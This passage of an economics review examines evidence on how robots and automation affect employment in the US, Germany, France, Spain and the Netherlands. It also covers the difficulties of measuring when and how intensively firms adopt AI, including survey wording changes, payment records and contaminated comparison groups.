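Standard statistical methods also understate the uncertainty of the estimates when distant towns share an industry, because they treat those towns as independent pieces of evidence. A slump in car sales, for example, hits car towns in both Ohio and Tennessee.

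Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018) showed how serious this can be in *Shift-Share Designs*. They invented random shocks for each industry, combined them with the real job mix of US commuting zones, and tested whether the resulting exposure appeared to affect real changes in local employment and wages. Because the shocks were random, a test with a 5 percent error rate should have found a significant effect in about 5 percent of attempts, but the usual methods found one in up to 55 percent. Adão and colleagues proposed corrected standard errors (a measure of an estimate's uncertainty), which were substantially larger in some well-known applications.

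Acemoglu and Restrepo recalculated the uncertainty in their estimates using a similar correction proposed by Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel. They found no systematic difference, probably because their controls already accounted for the main shocks that similar towns shared. The American result therefore holds up against this objection better than many shift-share results might. It could still be biased if the few industries that adopted the most robots also suffered other shocks.

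### Germany lost factory jobs and gained others

Germany had many more robots per worker than the United States, so it should have shown larger losses if robots always reduced local employment. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the same design to 402 German local labor markets between 1994 and 2014, using robot adoption in seven other European countries as their instrument. They predicted a gain of 4.6 robots per thousand workers in the average region. The most exposed regions were home to Volkswagen, Audi and BMW plants.

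Robots had no detectable effect on total local employment. Each robot eliminated about 1.7 factory jobs in the region and added about 2 jobs outside manufacturing, mostly at companies that sell services to other businesses, such as IT, cleaning and security. In the American zones, by contrast, employment in local services fell along with factory employment.

The German estimates of job losses in factories and job gains in services are both uncertain. By conventional methods, the factory loss is almost three times its standard error, well above the usual significance threshold of about two. When Dauth and colleagues applied the correction from Adão and colleagues, it fell to 1.6 times its standard error. The gain in services is also about 1.6 times its standard error. The data are consistent with jobs moving from factories to services, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the point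 estimates alone.

The German regions also fail the test of parallel earlier trends. Unexpectedly, manufacturing jobs grew faster before 1994 in the regions that would later be more exposed to robots, so an existing decline can't explain the later losses.

The gains in service jobs came mainly from robots in car making, while factory job losses per robot were similar across industries. Dauth and colleagues suggest that productivity gains were especially large in car making, and that Germany's large car exports may have helped. If robots let German car makers sell more abroad, local IT and security suppliers would have gained work, while some of the jobs lost at competing firms would have been in other countries. This would help explain why Germany did better than the United States, but the regional comparison can't confirm it.

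### Young people who were never hired

German social security records track individuals from job to job, so Dauth and colleagues could see which workers were affected by the loss of factory jobs. In regions with more robots, people who already worked in manufacturing in 1994 were more likely to stay at the same plant. Most of this increase came from people who changed occupations with the same employer, typically to less routine and better-paid work.

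Fewer people already in manufacturing moved to other factories, which offset the gain from staying at the same one. Overall, they accounted for only about a sixth of the fall in factory employment. Young people who entered the labor market after 1994 accounted for more than half of it, because factories hired fewer of them, and many started their careers in services instead. In exposed regions the young were also more likely to get a university degree and less likely to complete an apprenticeship, so counting lost factory jobs may overstate their long-run losses, and some may have ended up better off.

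The transition also significantly reduced the earnings of existing workers who had to leave their original plant or manufacturing altogether. Those who stayed earned more, and average earnings hardly changed.

Job protection may have influenced who lost work to robots. In regions with above-average union membership, robots raised the chance of staying at the same plant about twice as much as elsewhere, and the estimated fall in factory employment was about a third as large. Dauth and colleagues caution that unionized regions may differ in other ways, and the estimates of the fall are imprecise for both groups of regions. The pattern fits the idea that firms that face high dismissal costs retrain people instead of replacing them.

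### Gains in French commuting zones

In *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023) used detailed records of French manufacturing to study the commuting zones where firms invested most in modern equipment, including automation. They used an event study, which follows outcomes over the years before and after a change. Zones with more investment ended up with higher employment and wages, so the productivity effect was larger than the displacement effect.

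The French and American results may differ partly because the studies counted different things. Modern manufacturing capital includes much more than robots, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found that other kinds of investment had different effects in the United States too. Growth in total capital, or in computers and other information technology, did not reduce employment in the zones exposed to it, and if anything raised it. A French estimate that combines robots with other machinery could therefore be positive even if robots alone reduced employment.

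The studies also differ in how they measured adoption. The French researchers used investment that firms chose to make, which could look better for jobs than it was if the firms that invested were already more likely to grow. The American study avoided that problem by predicting adoption from robot use in Europe and the local job mix in 1970, but it relies heavily on the assumption that car towns had no other problems that affected jobs.

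## Why do studies of robot-using firms disagree?

Most economists who compare robot-using firms with other firms find that the robot users added more jobs. They have reported this for France, Spain, the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, Canada and the United States. Yet American commuting zones with more robots lost jobs, German regions with more robots lost factory jobs, and researchers who study whole industries often find losses too. One reason for the disagreement is that robot users take work from their competitors. Another is that growing firms are more likely to buy robots. Some of the disagreement also arises because some researchers count many other machines along with robots.

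### Jobs taken from competitors

Suppose two firms make metal shelving and each employs 100 people. One buys robots, cuts its prices and wins some of the other's customers. It needs fewer people per shelf, but it sells so many more shelves that its staff grows to 110. The other firm loses orders and shrinks to 85. A difference-in-differences comparison gives

(110 − 100) − (85 − 100) = 10 + 15 = 25,

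which suggests that the robots created 25 jobs. But the two firms together went from 200 workers to 195, so the market lost five. The comparison went wrong because the rival's 15 lost jobs were themselves an effect of the robots, and the calculation counted them as gains for the adopter.

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, measured how robots affected both the French manufacturers that bought them and those firms' competitors. They identified robot buyers from a government survey, suppliers' client lists, customs records and tax files. Of 55,390 firms active from 2010 to 2015, 598 bought robots in that period. These buyers were 1 percent of the firms but had 20 percent of the jobs.

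Over the five years, hours worked grew 10.9 percent more at the robot buyers than at other firms in the same industry with similar initial size and productivity. Value added, which is sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services, grew 20 percent more, while workers' share of it fell by 4.3 percentage points. Among exporters, for which the researchers had price data, robot buyers' prices fell, which is consistent with their undercutting rivals.

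The researchers then calculated how much competition each firm faced from robot users. For each industry a firm sells in, they multiplied the industry's share of the firm's sales by the share of the industry's sales made by other firms with robots, then added up the results. Suppose other firms with robots make 30 percent of sales in kitchen furniture and 5 percent in office furniture. A firm that makes 60 percent of its sales in kitchen furniture and 40 percent in office furniture has a score of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20 percent. A firm with 90 percent of its sales in kitchen furniture and the rest in office furniture has a score of 27.5 percent. Both firms sell mainly kitchen furniture, so a slump across that industry would affect both and could not by itself explain why one did worse.

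Firms that faced more competition from robot users employed fewer people. A 10-point increase in this exposure was associated with 2.5 percent fewer hours worked. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the effect on a whole industry by adding robot buyers' gains to their competitors' losses. Robot buyers employed 20 percent of the workers and grew by 3.5 percent after accounting for their rivals' robots, so their growth raised industry employment by 0.7 percent. Losses at competitors lowered it by 3.9 percent. Overall, a 20-point rise in robot adoption was associated with a 3.2 percent fall in industry employment.

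That total is less certain than the growth of the robot buyers. The plausible range for the competitors' loss runs from about 0.4 to 4.6 percent for every ten points. The figures also give large firms more weight than small ones. When every firm counts equally, competitors lose only about 1 percent for every ten points and robot buyers gain 10.6 percent, so the industry's total becomes a small gain instead of a loss. The researchers preferred the weighted figures because they wanted to know about total jobs, and that is the better choice for this question. But it means that whether the industry gains or loses jobs in the estimate depends on a fairly small number of large firms.

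The French calculation covers only firms that survived from 2010 to 2015, so it misses the jobs lost at firms that closed because robot users took their customers. It also omits jobs created in other industries, which may have gained from cheaper goods.

Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020), in *Robots and Firms*, found losses among competitors in Spain as well. They used an annual survey of about 1,900 manufacturers from 1990 to 2016, which asked about robot use every four years. Firms that adopted robots added about 10 percent more jobs within four years than firms that did not. When robot users made half of an industry's sales, firms without robots had 10 percent fewer jobs than they would have had in an industry with no robots. Firms without robots were also more likely to close.

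The 10 percent gain for Spanish adopters is measured against other firms in the same industry and year. If the adopters caused those firms to shrink, part of the 10 percent reflects the other firms' losses, as in the shelving example, and the adopters' own staff may have grown by much less.

The same pattern appears in Germany, but the effects are smaller. Benmelech and Zator (2023), in *Robots and Firm Investment*, found that firms that bought robots later hired more people, while employment in the industries and regions with the most robots grew about 0.3 percent less than elsewhere between 2005 and 2015, or about 0.03 percent less a year. They cautioned that the comparison may partly reflect faster growth in industries that use few robots.

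### Who gained and lost inside Dutch firms

Total hours worked at a firm can rise while some of its workers lose out. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) uses linked records to follow both firms and their employees in Dutch industry from 2009 to 2020. It counts a firm as a robot user once the firm has imported more than €2,500 worth of robots, which 218 of 46,914 firms did. Hours worked at these firms rose 4.3 percent more than at comparable firms, and value added rose 14.9 percent more.

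They measured competition more simply than the French study did, because they did not know which products each firm sold. Their measure is the share of an industry's sales made by robot users, excluding the firm's own sales. If an industry sells €100 million a year, robot users make €60 million of that, and a firm without robots makes €20 million, that firm's score is 60 / (100 − 20), or 75 percent. Among firms without robots, a rise of one standard deviation in this score, a fairly typical difference between firms, cut hours worked by 6 percent.

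The researchers then split workers into those whose tasks robots could take over and everyone else. They tried three definitions of the directly affected group: people in routine blue-collar jobs, people in occupations involving tasks such as welding or painting, and people with little schooling. In the first version of the analysis, hourly wages of routine blue-collar workers fell by about 5.4 percent when their firm adopted robots, and their colleagues' wages rose by about 3.4 percent.

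Much of that contrast existed before the firms adopted robots. The first version accounted for each firm's average pay, but not for an unusually wide gap between, say, a firm's engineers and its welders. If robot-using firms already employed especially well-paid engineers, the estimated effect of robots would include that gap. Acemoglu and colleagues addressed this with worker fixed effects, which add a separate constant for each worker so that the analysis compares people's pay with their own earlier pay.

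With that change, the gain for indirectly affected workers shrank to 1.5 percent, and the loss for routine blue-collar workers shrank to 0.8 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero. But when the researchers compared colleagues in the same firm and year, pay for the routine workers still fell by a statistically significant 2.3 percent relative to the others.

The effects on jobs were weaker. Directly affected workers were about 1.2 percentage points less likely than their colleagues to stay in work, though this estimate is imprecise. The researchers suggest that strict Dutch dismissal rules may have slowed layoffs and discouraged hiring.

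Hours worked by existing employees fell by about 2 percent after their firm adopted robots, even though total hours at robot-using firms rose. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that the analysis of individuals follows only people who already had a job, while the firm's total includes new hires. A study that followed only existing staff would therefore find a loss at the same firms where a study of headcount would find a gain.

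### Growing firms buy robots

Robot users usually differed from other firms before they had robots. In Spain, firms that adopted robots between 1990 and 1998 had over 50 percent more workers in 2016 than in 1998, while firms that never used them had over 20 percent fewer. Koch and colleagues found that the adopters already had higher output and productivity before adoption and were more likely to export. The raw gap of more than 70 percentage points is therefore far larger than the effect of the robots.

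Their estimate of 10 percent comes from comparisons that try to remove this head start. In one version, they estimated each firm's probability of adopting robots from its sales, productivity, recent growth and other features, then gave more weight to firms whose choice was unlikely. A firm with a one-in-five chance of adopting counted five times (1 divided by 0.2) if it adopted and 1.25 times (1 divided by 0.8) if it did not. This weighting makes adopters and non-adopters similar in the features used to estimate the probability, but it can't adjust for things the survey did not record, such as a large order that a firm expects next year.

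Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues argue in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* (2023) that such orders account for the apparent job gains in France. They used customs records to identify robot importers among 57,110 manufacturers between 1994 and 2013. Only 859 imported robots, and these had about 11 times as many workers on average as the rest. In a simple comparison with fixed effects for firms and for each industry in each year, importers had 10.6 percent more employees after they started importing, close to the French estimate for 2010 to 2015.

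The researchers also found that importers' employment grew about 9 percent more than other firms' did between five years and one year before the first import. The parallel trends assumption clearly fails here. By the year after the import, the importers' relative employment had risen another 5 percent, but about half of that gain then faded.

Bonfiglioli and colleagues describe the fading as employment losses that followed adoption. On its own, the fading is weak evidence of displacement. Five years after the import, the importers' relative employment was still about 3 percent above its level in the year before the import, although the estimate is imprecise. A firm that had finished a burst of growth might also show the same pattern without adopting any robots.

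#### Why demand can hide job losses

The researchers set out a model that shows how rising demand can mislead a simple comparison. In the model, machines do a share κ of a firm's tasks and people do the rest. More automation raises the firm's employment only if

(σ − 1) × ln(w/r) > 1 / (1 − κ),

where w/r is the cost of a worker relative to a machine, and σ measures how strongly customers respond to prices. If σ is 2, a price cut of 1 percent raises the quantity sold by about 2 percent. The left side of the formula is the productivity effect, and the right side is the displacement effect.

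Suppose workers cost twice as much as machines and a firm raises the share of tasks done by machines from 20 to 30 percent. If the elasticity of demand for its product (σ) is 2, its employment falls by about 6 percent. If σ is 4, its lower prices increase sales enough to raise employment by about 8 percent. Adopting the same robots can therefore reduce employment at one firm and raise it at another.

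Now suppose the first firm also wins a big contract. It hires people to fill the extra orders, and because it is now larger, automating becomes worth the upfront cost. Its headcount and number of robots rise together, even though the robots alone would have reduced employment.

#### Measuring exposure before the robots arrive

To get around this problem, Bonfiglioli and colleagues gave each firm an exposure score based on conditions at the start of the period, rather than on whether it had bought robots. They multiplied the share of the firm's 1994 workforce in occupations that robots could replace by a measure of how many robots the other firms in its industry had relative to their total capital. A firm with many welders in an industry without robots gets a low score, as does a firm of engineers in an industry with many robots.

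The researchers also controlled separately for each firm's share of replaceable workers and for its industry, which makes the design a form of difference-in-differences. Suppose that firms with many replaceable workers grow more slowly than firms with few, by 0.5 points a year in an industry with few robots and by 0.9 points in an industry with many robots. The researchers would attribute the additional 0.4 points to robots, because the 0.5-point gap would have existed anyway.

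More exposed firms lost jobs relative to others and were more likely to start importing robots. The researchers compared a firm with 52 percent of its workers in replaceable jobs to one with 20 percent. Being in an industry in the top quarter for suitability to robots, rather than the bottom quarter, reduced the first firm's employment growth by 0.36 percentage points a year more than the second's, or nearly 4 points over a decade.

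This estimate does not depend on the car industry. It hardly changed when the researchers dropped that industry, and their data did not include France's two largest car makers to begin with. It also held up when they controlled for each industry's initial imports and exports.

The biggest weakness is that the researchers found the same effect among firms that never imported a robot. If exposure reduces jobs by leading firms to install robots, firms without robots should show little effect. The researchers treat the result as a sign that their estimate is robust, and the customs data may have missed some robot users, since a firm could buy from a French distributor. But the same result would also appear if the score reflected something else that hurt firms with many welders and assemblers in those industries. One possibility is business stealing, because these firms also faced the most competitors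 with robots.

The result also depends on how the researchers measured an industry's suitability for robots. When they used robot numbers from the United States instead of France, the estimated effect on employment was positive but not statistically significant. They argue that the American data, which cover only 13 broad sectors, are too coarse to separate the effect of robots from that of other favorable changes in an industry. The main estimate is only about twice its standard error, so a small change could make it inconclusive.

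Some firms buy robots because they can't find workers. Benmelech and Zator found that German firms invested more in automation when they had trouble filling vacancies. Without robots, such a firm might have left jobs unfilled and turned down orders. In that case, robots can raise output and headcount without displacing anyone who worked there.

### Robots or machinery in general?

The sharpest disagreement is between studies that use records of the same French manufacturers. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand and Product Market Dynamics*, found that investment between 1995 and 2017 raised employment at the plant, at the firm and across the industry, including among unskilled industrial workers. Sales, exports and profits rose, consumer prices fell, and wages did not change.

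They used changes in the productivity of foreign companies that make industrial machinery as an instrument for investment, instead of simply comparing firms that invested with firms that did not. Suppose one French bottle maker has always bought its machines in Germany and another has always bought them in Italy. If German machine makers become more productive and can sell more cheaply, the first bottle maker has a reason to invest that is unrelated to demand for its bottles. If it then hires more people than the second, the new machines are the likely cause. This is a shift-share design, in which firms' earlier links to suppliers are the shares and the suppliers' productivity changes are the shifts. It would fail if whatever changed at the German suppliers also affected their French customers in some other way.

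Aghion and colleagues can therefore answer the objection that growing firms invest more. The French study that found a 3.2 percent loss has no instrument, so other differences between firms could partly explain both the gains it found for robot buyers and the losses it found for competitors. But the two sides measured different things, because Aghion and colleagues counted robots together with other equipment.

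Bonfiglioli and colleagues think the results differ because the studies measure different equipment. Robots replicate human actions, while other equipment is more likely to make people more productive at jobs they still do. A new furnace, for example, may allow a factory to produce more without taking over anyone's tasks. To test this, they widened their measure from robots to all machinery for lifting, handling, loading and welding. The estimated effect on employment shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant. This is closer to the employment gain that Aghion and colleagues found, but does not reproduce it.

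Robots are also a small part of what factories buy. Benmelech and Zator estimate that they make up almost 2 percent of investment in manufacturing and less than 0.3 percent of equipment spending across the whole economy. An estimate for equipment in general therefore mostly reflects other machines. Earlier work by three of the same economists fits this explanation. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Aghion, Antonin and Simon Bunel reported negative effects on regional employment in France in a 2019 paper. Researchers who later pooled studies of robots count that paper among those with negative results.

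Hirvonen and colleagues also used a broad measure when they studied investment in advanced equipment in Finland. The equipment included robots and other technologies, some automated and some not. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the study found no negative effect on low-skilled workers.

Broad measures of automation do not always give reassuring results, though. Bessen and colleagues studied Dutch firms that sharply increased their spending on automation services from outside suppliers, a category much wider than robots. They report that workers at these firms became more likely to leave their jobs, even though the firms were adding workers overall and growing faster than others.

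Studies that measure only robots don't always find job losses either. Koch and colleagues measured robots specifically and found that Spanish firms that adopted them grew, even after accounting for computer-controlled machine tools and computer-assisted design. Those technologies were also associated with higher employment, but only robots reduced labor costs as a share of the value of a firm's output.

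Aghion and colleagues point to the location of competitors as another reason for the gap. They found that investment raised an industry's total employment only if the industry faced import competition. They attribute this to business stealing between countries, since jobs lost at foreign competitors do not count against French employment.

This helps explain why a study of French industry could find either a gain or a loss, depending on which industries carry more weight. It does not show how much of the gap comes from competition and how much from the type of machine. A direct test would apply the foreign-supplier instrument to robots alone, but the estimate would probably be imprecise because so few firms buy robots.

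### What an average of 644 estimates can mean

Some researchers have combined the conflicting results statistically in meta-analyses. Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2025), in *Robots vs. Workers*, collected 644 estimates of the effect of robots on employment from 33 studies. They concluded that the overall relationship is minimal, but found adverse results for the United States, manufacturing and middle-skilled occupations. In the 19 studies that covered wages, the average effect on wages was also close to zero.

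The individual estimates use different units, such as jobs per robot, percentage changes in hours, and employment rates. An earlier version of the same work, Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2024), in *Will robot replace workers?*, shows how they put the estimates on one scale. They converted each into a partial correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1, with the formula

r = t / √(t² + df),

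where t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of observations. The average was −0.02.

A partial correlation coefficient has no units, so it can't be converted into jobs. A study with 100 degrees of freedom and a t-statistic of −2 has a coefficient of about −0.20. A study with the same t-statistic but 10,000 degrees of freedom has a coefficient of about −0.02, even though both may have found that each robot eliminated three jobs. The coefficient reflects how much of the variation in employment is associated with robots, which is bound to be small where many other things also affect employment. In a large dataset, it can be close to zero even when the effect matters a good deal to the people concerned.

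Averaging also mixes answers to different questions. In the shelving example, a study of firms would report a gain of 25 jobs and a study of the market would report a loss of five. Their average, a gain of 10, matches the adopter's growth only by coincidence and does not measure the change in the market's jobs. If researchers published five more studies of firms, the average would rise even though nothing had changed in any factory.

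Guarascio and colleagues looked at which features of a study went with better or worse results. The negative finding for the United States was clear for both employment and wages. In this earlier version, the results for manufacturing and medium-skilled workers concerned only wages. Estimates of long-run effects were also somewhat more negative, though not in every version of the analysis. If this pattern is real, many studies of firms may miss some of the losses because they cover short periods.

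A simple average also depends on which results get published, and it will be too far from zero if journals prefer striking findings. When Guarascio and colleagues corrected for this using several methods, their estimate for employment moved from −0.02 to between −0.004 and 0.007, which is practically zero. They found a stronger preference for negative results in the studies of wages. *Robots and wages* (2025), a separate meta-analysis of 2,468 estimates from 55 papers, also put the average effect on wages close to zero. It found signs of a preference for negative results only in research on the United States.

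Publication bias may therefore explain part of the difference between wage findings for the United States and those for other countries, though the job losses found in American commuting zones held up under several checks.

Research on productivity also raises doubts about how much robots contributed to the gains at robot-using firms. Schneider (2025), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, pooled more than 1,800 estimates from 85 studies and found that robots had raised productivity only slightly at best, with strong signs that positive results were more likely to be published. If that is right, robots alone are unlikely to explain why value added rose 15 or 20 percent more at adopters than at other firms. Some of that growth probably came from the demand that led firms to buy robots, and some from customers taken from rivals.

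An average effect near zero can also combine gains in some circumstances with losses in others. *Robots, ICT and employment*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, compared industries in 20 European Union countries between 1995 and 2020. More robots were associated with higher employment in industries that had started without robots or invested little in information technology, and with lower employment in industries that already had some robots and invested heavily in information technology. These are correlations, not causal estimates, but they suggest that the average result may describe very few industries.

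Guarascio and colleagues also found that studies tended to report better outcomes for jobs when they did not use an instrument or otherwise account for why firms adopt robots. This is the expected pattern if growing firms are the ones that buy robots, as they were in France and Spain.

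## How can anyone tell which firms use AI, and since when?

Economists could date robot purchases by French and Dutch manufacturers from import records, because robots have their own customs code. But a firm can start using AI without buying anything. An employee might open a free ChatGPT account, the supplier of the firm's accounting software might add a chatbot in an update, or an engineer might build a tool on a model that anyone can download. Even firms that pay usually take out a subscription, which is harder to trace than equipment.

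### Asking firms

The largest survey of AI use is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses with employees and sends each one a questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, put the response rate at around 10 percent from November 2025 to February 2026, when about 117,000 businesses answered. The businesses that didn't reply may use AI more or less than those that did.

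The Bureau has also changed its question. From 2023 it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". A law firm whose clerks drafted emails with ChatGPT could reasonably have said no. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions". *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that the share of manufacturers using AI more than doubled between the old series and the new one. The rate for all firms rose from just under 10 percent in September 2025 to 17.3 percent in November. It had risen by only 3.9 points over the previous year, so most of the jump must come from the new wording.

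This is a serious flaw for attribution, because a firm that answered no in September and yes in December looks like a new adopter when perhaps only the question had changed. The Bureau reworded the question again on October 19, 2026, after an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, worried that the new wording might distort the answers. The change has made little visible difference so far. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the Census figures by the consultant Kent Applied, shows AI use at 24.6 percent in the last survey before the change and at 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the next two.

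Denmark has a better record of when firms began using AI. Statistics Denmark surveys firms about their use of information technology every year, following a common European design, and it kept the AI questions in 2022 when Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, dropped them. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study from Denmark's central bank, points out that a Danish firm that answered no in 2022 and yes in 2023 must have started in between, whereas a firm elsewhere in Europe that answered yes in 2023 has no 2022 answer and could have been using AI for years. In the study's data, the share of firms using AI rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2025.

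Executives give much higher figures. A four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 percent of firms actively used AI. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which polls American executives, found that firms that had adopted AI employed 78 percent of the workforce in November 2025.

### Job advertisements, payments and vendor logs

Other researchers infer AI use from the traces it leaves instead of using questionnaires. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, searched the text of job postings for "GenAI integrator" roles, which are jobs building generative AI into a firm's work. They matched the postings to résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. The method covers many firms, and the dates on the postings help show when each firm adopted AI. But a firm that only buys its staff chatbot subscriptions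 needs no integrator, so it would count as a non-adopter. The method could also miss adopters that have stopped hiring, because they post no jobs, and this is a problem for studying whether AI reduces hiring.

Payment records are more direct evidence of AI use. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, used records on 21,559 US firms from Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bills. They dated adoption to the first of three consecutive months in which a firm spent at least $100 on AI. This rule excludes firms where an employee tries a tool once, but it would also miss a firm that pays for a year's licenses all at once.

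Ramp also publishes an AI index with a much lower threshold, which counts any payment to an AI vendor during the month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). The index leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, and it doesn't measure how much people use AI (FRED Blog, 2026, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*). Ramp's customers are also not typical firms. Kharazian and colleagues think their sample leans toward technology-minded companies and office work.

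Software vendors hold the most exact records, since they know when they issued each license and whether anyone logged in. Economists have used such data for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. But one vendor's records can't show whether a firm without a license uses a competitor's product. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that published analyses of chat logs have a similar gap, because they contain no information about people who don't use the chatbot. These analyses also tend to misclassify what users are doing. In one, more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations fell under editing documents, a task that belongs to occupations with only 2.4 percent of workers. Most of those users were probably lawyers, researchers or managers editing as part of other work.

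### Why the rates run from 25 to 78 percent

Bick and colleagues survey workers instead, using their Real-Time Population Survey of about 5,000 American adults each quarter. Employed respondents see the ten most important tasks in their occupation and report which ones they do and which they regularly do with generative AI. The sample comes from an online panel, but its results on employment, hours and earnings match government surveys well. Because the data come from individuals, they can't show what happened to employment at their firms.

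| Measure | Population | What counts as use | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey, tabulated by Kent Applied | US firms with employees | Any business function, last two weeks | 25% (to November 1, 2026) |
| Worker survey, cited by Henseke | US workers | Generative AI on the job | 43% (early 2026) |
| Ramp index, cited by Benaich | Ramp's business customers | Any payment to an AI vendor that month | 55.9% (September 2026) |
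| Danish survey, reported by B.T. | Danish firms with more than ten employees | Text analysis, automated workflows and similar uses | 59% (2026) |
| Executive survey, reported by Allen | US workers, by employer | Firm has adopted AI | 78% (November 2025) |

The worker figure comes from Henseke's *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which also reports that 12 percent of European workers used generative AI in 2024. The Danish figure comes from *Danske virksomheder bruger i stigende grad kunstig intelligens* (2026), an article in the newspaper B.T. on the official statistics.

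Some of the spread comes from how researchers weight firms. If nine firms have 10 employees each, a tenth has 410, and only the largest uses AI, then 10 percent of firms have adopted it but 82 percent of employees work for an adopter. The Census Bureau counts firms, while the Atlanta Fed counts the people who work for them. Allen thinks this difference and the mix of firms in each sample are probably the main reasons for the gap.

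Weighting by employment seems to explain the smaller part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that it raised the Census adoption rate from 18 to 32 percent, which closes 14 of the 60 points between 18 and 78. The rest must come from who answers and how they understand the question. About one in ten Census respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI, and others may think the question refers to something more substantial than a few chatbot accounts. Senior executives have a better overview, but Allen suggests they may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

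A worker survey will usually show lower AI use than an executive survey, even if everyone answers accurately. If 30 people at a firm of 100 use AI, the executive's "yes" applies to all 100 employees, while the worker survey counts 30.

### Getting the start date wrong

Misdating the start of adoption by a year can hide its effect completely. Suppose a firm of 100 people begins using free chatbots in January 2023 and loses one job every quarter as a result. It buys its first subscription in January 2024, when it has 96 people, and a year later it has 92. A researcher who dates adoption from the subscription counts four lost jobs instead of eight. A researcher who also compares the firm with its own earlier trend finds no effect, because headcount was already falling by four a year before the recorded start.

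Each measure can misdate when a firm started using AI. Payment records show the month a firm first paid but miss any earlier free use. The Danish survey includes free use but can only place the start somewhere between two annual surveys. The Census Bureau asks about the last two weeks and drops each firm after a year, so a firm that says yes in its first survey could have started at any time before then.

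### Hidden users among the non-adopters

Workers often use AI even when their firm has not adopted it. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as accounting, law and software development. At workplaces that neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training, about 40 percent of workers had used one for work, and roughly 7 percent used one daily. In the United States, the Census researchers found that workers used AI at 23 percent of firms, more than the 18 percent of firms that used it in a business function.

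When such firms end up in the comparison group, the estimated effect shrinks toward zero. Suppose AI reduces employment by 10 percent at every firm where people use it, and employment elsewhere doesn't change. A researcher compares 100 recorded adopters with 100 recorded non-adopters of the same size, but at 40 of the non-adopters the staff use AI on their own accounts. Employment in the comparison group falls by 4 percent on average, and the estimate is

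−10 − (−4) = −6 percent.

If 20 of the recorded adopters bought licenses that nobody uses, employment in their group falls by only 8 percent, and the estimate drops to −4 percent. In general,

estimated effect = true effect × (share of real users among recorded adopters − share of real users among recorded non-adopters).

If AI use has an effect of −10 and the share using it is 0.8 in one group and 0.4 in the other, comparing the groups gives −10 × (0.8 − 0.4) = −4. At Danish workplaces that combined encouragement, company chatbots and training, 93 percent of workers had used a chatbot, 53 points more than at workplaces that did none of these. Comparing the two kinds of workplace therefore captures only about half of the difference between everyone using AI and nobody using it.

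The shrinkage is this predictable only if the recording errors are unrelated to employment. If AI leads some firms to stop hiring altogether, they post no advertisements, and a measure based on job postings would misclassify them as non-adopters. The comparison group would then include the employment declines at the firms AI affected most, and AI could appear to create jobs.

### An hour a week

A yes-or-no measure of AI use groups a firm whose marketing team occasionally asks a chatbot for slogans with one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. Light use is far more common. In November 2025, 41 percent of American workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12 percent had used it daily in the previous week. Among US executives, 35 percent reported using AI for up to an hour a week. Of the firms in the Census survey that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or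 fewer business functions.

If one adopter in four uses AI heavily and cuts employment by 8 percent, while the other three change nothing, the average adopter shows a loss of 2 percent, which many studies would be too small to detect. Kharazian and colleagues separate heavy from light adopters by dividing a firm's average monthly AI spending in the first three months of adoption by its headcount just before adoption. A firm with 50 staff that spends $500, $700 and $1,800 has an intensity of 3,000 / (3 × 50), or $20 per employee per month. Employment changed noticeably only at the heaviest spenders. Spending is still only a rough guide to displacement, because two engineers with large bills can produce the same average as modest use by everyone.

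### Running out of firms to compare

The last difficulty is that firms without AI are becoming scarce, which better records can't solve. In Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026), 83 percent of enterprises with at least 100 employees used AI, and 96 percent of those in information and communication services. The Dutch rate more than doubled in a year to four in ten firms, according to CBS's *AI-gebruik bedrijven ruim verdubbeld, sterkste toename in mkb* (2026). A large software company that still avoids AI in 2026 probably has an unusual reason, such as a secretive client or a failing business, so its employment is a poor guide to what employment at other software companies would have been without AI. Bonin and colleagues conclude that non-users in Denmark were no longer a credible comparison group by 2025.

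They therefore followed firms that first reported AI use in 2023, when most others had not started. But these early adopters were larger and had more educated workers than other firms, and the tools they began with were much weaker than those of 2026. Kharazian and colleagues instead use one of the newer estimators for staggered adoption, with later adopters as the comparison group. This makes the groups more alike, but if one firm adopts in 2024 and the other in 2026, the comparison ends after two years, when slow effects may not have appeared. Once nearly everyone has adopted, researchers can still compare heavy users with light ones, but this would measure the effect of using more AI, not of using it at all.

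### Who holds the records

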